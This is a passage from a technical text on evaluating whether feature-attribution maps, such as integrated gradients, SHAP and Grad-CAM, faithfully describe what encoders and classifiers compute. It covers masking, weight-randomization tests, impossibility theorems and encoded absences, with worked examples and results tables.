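A map may still be wrong about the network even if the analyst chooses a sensible baseline, takes enough steps and reports everything. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution describes what the network computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to a person. For example, a map that highlights the tumour in a breast scan is plausible, but it isn't faithful if covering the tumour barely changes the network's output.

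In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) call a map faithful only if it marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Faithfulness in this sense depends on the network's actual behavior, not on the disease, so they could test maps on a scan classifier that was right only 57% of the time.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the network's training covered inputs changed in that way. The most common tests measure agreement but handle validity poorly.

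### Hiding the top-ranked inputs

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested label-free importance by hiding the highest-scoring input features and measuring how far the embedding moved:

‖h(x) − h(x with the top M features set to their baseline values)‖.

If the scores are right, hiding the top-ranked features should move the embedding further than hiding others. This test was run on three encoders: one trained to remove noise from handwritten digits, one trained to reconstruct electrocardiograms, and one trained on small photographs without labels. On each encoder, hiding the first few features moved the embedding sharply, and hiding lower-ranked ones added less and less. The shifts were much larger than those from hiding random features. Integrated gradients did better than the other attribution methods on all three encoders.

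This is direct evidence that integrated gradients can find the inputs that matter to an embedding. Its advantage may come partly from the test's design, since both the method and the test measure change from a baseline. The test also checks the merged scores, not the row for any one latent dimension.

Even for merged scores, the test can give a different result from a correct calculation. In the small encoder at (2, 1), the label-free scores are 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero moves the embedding from (2, 1) to (0, 0), and setting x₂ to zero moves it to (0, 2). Both shifts have length √5, so the two inputs matter equally by this test.

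An analyst can test a single row by measuring the change in that latent dimension alone. For h₂, hiding x₁ lowers the value from 1 to 0, and hiding x₂ raises it from 1 to 2. These directions agree with the attributions, 2 and −1. But hiding x₁ lowers h₂ by only 1 of the 2 units attributed to it, because the ReLU stops h₂ from going below zero.

### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to masking is the one Sundararajan and colleagues raised about their own test, that it produces unnatural inputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and that training has produced the latent dimension

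h = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)².

The squared term is zero for every real input, so training did not push the encoder to remove it. At (1, 1), integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives (1, 0), which correctly describes the encoder's behavior on real data. Hiding x₁ raises h from 1 to 10, and hiding x₂ raises it to 11. The masking test would therefore rank x₂ first, based on the encoder's response to input combinations that never occur.

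*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a network's behaviour on inputs with a hidden region as extrapolation. One remedy is to fill the region with realistic content from a generative model, but this requires checking the generative model too.

Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy, remove-and-retrain. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the tester removes the top-scoring pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. If the pixels were important, accuracy should drop sharply. Masked images now resemble the data the classifiers were trained on, but these classifiers are different networks from the one the map explains. If two genes carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a network retrained without the first can use the second and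 be just as accurate. The test is even harder to apply to a latent dimension, because a retrained encoder usually has no dimension that corresponds to, say, the old dimension 7.

Poolpol and colleagues compared several replacements for hidden patches of breast scans, including attention masking, which drops a patch from the network's calculations instead of painting over it. They hid patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better.

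| Order of hiding | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement, but the two leading methods swap places by less than the margin of error. The replacement has a clearer effect on how the methods compare with a random order. With black patches, the two leaders barely beat random and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random, while with attention masking all three do far better. The study didn't include integrated gradients.

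They also averaged each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses, as an analyst might merge the maps of several latent dimensions. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The test measured confidence in one diagnosis at a time, so a map that mixes all three was at a disadvantage. A merged map of an embedding would be at the same disadvantage in a test on a single latent dimension.

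Other papers also report problems with the tests. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that it is often hard to tell real attribution maps from random ones using existing masking tests. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that four tests, including remove-and-retrain, ranked the same methods differently. It also cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outscored leading methods on the usual measures.

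### Scrambling the network

A tester can also change the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that stays the same throughout can't describe anything the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the first test.

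Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after much of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline comes from the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) in the formula. If a latent dimension is a weighted sum, h = w·x, and the baseline is zero, the attributions are wᵢxᵢ. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount, which would violate completeness.) With random weights, the map is the original picture with each pixel multiplied by a random number, and it remains recognisable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this factor carries the input's structure into the map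 whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues add that the conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism in *A Note about* (2018). In handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, so with a black baseline every network gives those pixels a score of zero. They showed that two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are shared zeros. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and scrambled maps dropped to about 0.4. Two random lists multiplied by the same image gave 0.42, so the shared image accounted for the remaining correlation. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

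Sundararajan and Taly cautioned that this doesn't make the method trustworthy. It does matter in practice for gene data, where many genes have a count of zero in any one cell. Two encoders' attributions for a cell can look similar simply because both must be zero for those genes.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the test itself. They argue that in a picture with one object on a plain background, a correct map of the trained network may highlight the object, and so may a map of a random network. They paired photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from a certain group. Maps of the trained network marked the espresso, while maps of a random network marked both pictures. This held for guided backpropagation as well as for the plain gradient, so the earlier failure may have been due to the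 choice of images.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw in the usual score, which rewards maps for changing when layers are randomized. Random numbers generated without using the network would score very well. Some pixels should also keep their low attributions when the upper layers are randomized, because a pixel that has no effect on the lower layers can't affect the layers above them. In a separate test that covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients, the reverse of what the randomization test would suggest.

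Scrambling can therefore detect a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods that pass. An autoencoder has no labels to shuffle, but a tester could instead shuffle each gene's values among the patients to break the relationships between genes.

### The noise score

Bertolini and colleagues designed a version for embeddings. Their noise score is the average absolute difference between the map of a real image and the map of random noise, with both maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An informative embedding should produce very different maps for the two. They computed the score at each layer of ResNet18, with the latent dimensions as the targets, and compared the trained network with an untrained one.

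With the plain gradient, the two networks had clearly different scores even in the early layers. When gradients were multiplied by activations, the scores were indistinguishable in the early layers and differed only deeper in the network. Grad-CAM was useful only in the deepest layers. Integrated gradients wasn't tested, but it also multiplies by the input, so its pixel-level maps may have the same weakness. Explaining a latent dimension in terms of a deeper layer would reduce the problem, but it would give scores for hidden units instead of pixels.

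They also scrambled one layer at a time and found that the noise score tracked classification accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The intact network was 74.2% accurate. Scrambling layer 12 reduced accuracy to 63.7%, and scrambling most of the other layers reduced it to almost zero. Eight of the twelve networks they list were right less than 2% of the time, which means much of the correlation depends on how those eight were ordered. The score also measures how informative an embedding is, so a network could score high even if its maps highlighted the wrong pixels.

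### What the attribution can't reveal

Some failures don't depend on the test. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether raising a gene's activity slightly would raise or lower a latent dimension. With a single input feature, completeness fixes the attribution at g(x) − g(x′), whatever g does in between or close to x. Here are four functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function g(x) | Slope at x = 1 | Attribution |
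|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − ½) | 0 | 1 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − ½) | −1 | 1 |
| x + 10 ReLU(½ − x) | 1 | −4 |

The first three have the same attribution, although near the input one is rising, one is flat and one is falling. The first and last are identical near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The linearity and dummy axioms together imply this property.

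The theorem concerns a user who must decide between two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the second. Both are for the least favourable model. Then, for any decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

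Tossing a coin already achieves 1, with a half for each.

The result requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a vector of zeros. The possible models must also include functions that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, whether the output is a class score or an encoder's latent dimension. The proof changes the function away from the input, as in the table, until two models with opposite behaviour near the input have the same attribution.

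Trained networks may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between ½ and 1. This is true if the baselines average zero, but their statement omits that condition. For n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

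The experiments are harder to dismiss. They used eight datasets, five of tabular measurements and three of images, with ten networks trained on each. For 20 examples per dataset, they tested how well each method's results predicted whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance on almost every dataset. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tables but was also close to chance on the images. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, the low end of the usual range, but this probably isn't the main reason for its poor result, since SHAP doesn't use those steps and did about as badly.

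These results concern small changes near the input, for which the gradient is the more natural tool. The theorem doesn't show that integrated gradients divides up the difference from the baseline wrongly. But people often mistakenly take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature would raise the output. They may also take a zero attribution to mean that the feature has no effect, which the small encoder's rotated dimension k₁ showed to be wrong.

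### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently simple models. For a linear encoder, dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives exactly the slope. With a more flexible network, the user can test the feature directly by changing it and running the network again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose an output is zero if the network ignores a feature, and otherwise reaches at least 0.01 somewhere in an interval of width 0.05. Suppose also that it never changes by more than one unit per unit of input. Then the output stays above zero for at least 0.01 on each side of any point where it reaches 0.01. Unless the point is near an edge, that is a width of at least 0.02, or 40% of the interval. The chance that at least one of five random queries gives a nonzero output is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. For ten features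 that might act in combination, the same approach takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Direct queries suit encoders well, because one run of the encoder gives the new value of every latent dimension. The objection about unnatural inputs still applies, since changing one gene while holding the other 47,999 fixed may describe a cell that couldn't exist.

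A second impossibility result, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is that no ranking of features that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking is one without ties. The proof is short and has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. Suppose two genes always have the same activity, one encoder uses only the first gene, and an equally good encoder uses only the second. A faithful ranking puts a different gene first for each encoder, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Integrated gradients is not stable here, because it explains one particular encoder. A biologist who wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining has to accept ties between such genes.

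### Absent features

A network can also respond to something that isn't there. Take the latent dimension

h = ReLU(1 − x₁).

When x₁ is 0, h is 1. A baseline of zero has the same x₁ as the input, so the output doesn't change between them and every attribution is 0. The map is therefore blank, even though the absence of x₁ makes the dimension fully active.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. The unit needs a negative connection from the concept and some other source of activation, such as the bias of 1 in the example. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative connection to green and a positive one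 to the other colours. On an image without green, integrated gradients with a zero baseline highlighted the pixels of other colours, which appear in both classes.

Their remedy is to explain the same output on other inputs, including some that contain the missing concept. In the one-feature example, an input of x₁ = 1 lowers h from 1 to 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of −1, which reveals the suppression. Changing the baseline to 1 also works, because x₁ then gets an attribution of +1 on the input where it is absent (x₁ = 0). This is another reason to draw baselines from the data.

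Encoded absences are common in large image classifiers. For each channel in the final layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted into a corner of each either a small random patch or a small patch that had activated the channel least.

| | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

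The suppressing patches had a significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. They often showed related classes. For example, parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed a channel that responded to border collies.

The effect on the final predictions is less clear. Pasting eight suppressing patches into an image changed ResNet-50's prediction 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. Some of this difference may not come from suppression, because a patch of another dog also adds positive evidence for that dog. When Hesse and colleagues prevented the patches from raising any channel's activation, suppressing patches changed the prediction 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

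A correction that ignores the effect of a feature's absence can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured sticker beside it. A standard correction, which penalises attributions on the sticker for the "benign" output, raised accuracy on images without the bias from 51% to 77%. The network still treated a missing sticker as a sign of cancer, so it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a sticker. Penalising the sticker's attribution for the "malignant" output as well raised this to 43%. It also raised accuracy on the unbiased images to 81%, which matched a network trained without stickers.

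### From location to content

A map that passed every test would still only locate the inputs that moved a latent dimension. The same inputs can move dimensions with different contents, as with the position and size of a shape. The problem remains even when each input has a clear meaning. Let x₁ and x₂ again record whether a patient has each of two mutations, and compare two possible latent dimensions:

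| Patient | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | ½ |
| Second only | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions for a patient with both | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The first dimension detects the combination of the two mutations, and the second counts them. For a patient with both mutations, the two dimensions have identical values and attributions, and both sets of attributions are correct. More steps or a better path wouldn't distinguish the dimensions, because the attributions don't show how the inputs combine.

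An intervention does separate them. If we remove the second mutation from the patient's record, the first dimension drops to 0 and the second to ½. This takes one run of the encoder, and the altered record describes a patient who could exist.

A probe, the simple classifier from the discussion of concept vectors, is less decisive here. With a threshold of ¾, a probe trained to recognise patients with both mutations would classify every patient correctly on either dimension. Its success would prove that the dimension contains this information, but the dimension could contain other information too. A second probe, trained to recognise patients with at least one mutation, would succeed on the counting dimension and fail on the other.

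Decoding works in the opposite direction, reconstructing as much of the input as possible from the latent dimension. A decoder given the first dimension can recover only whether a patient has both mutations. Given the second, it can recover how many mutations the patient has, but not which one if there is only one. Decoding shows what a dimension preserves, but a later network may not use all of it. To find out what that network uses, an analyst has to change the latent dimension and observe the network's output.

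An analyst can try every combination when there are two mutations, but not when there are 48,000 genes, so a row of attributions is a reasonable way to choose which genes to change first. The experiment should also include some of the genes with a score of zero, especially those that are silent in both the input and the baseline.
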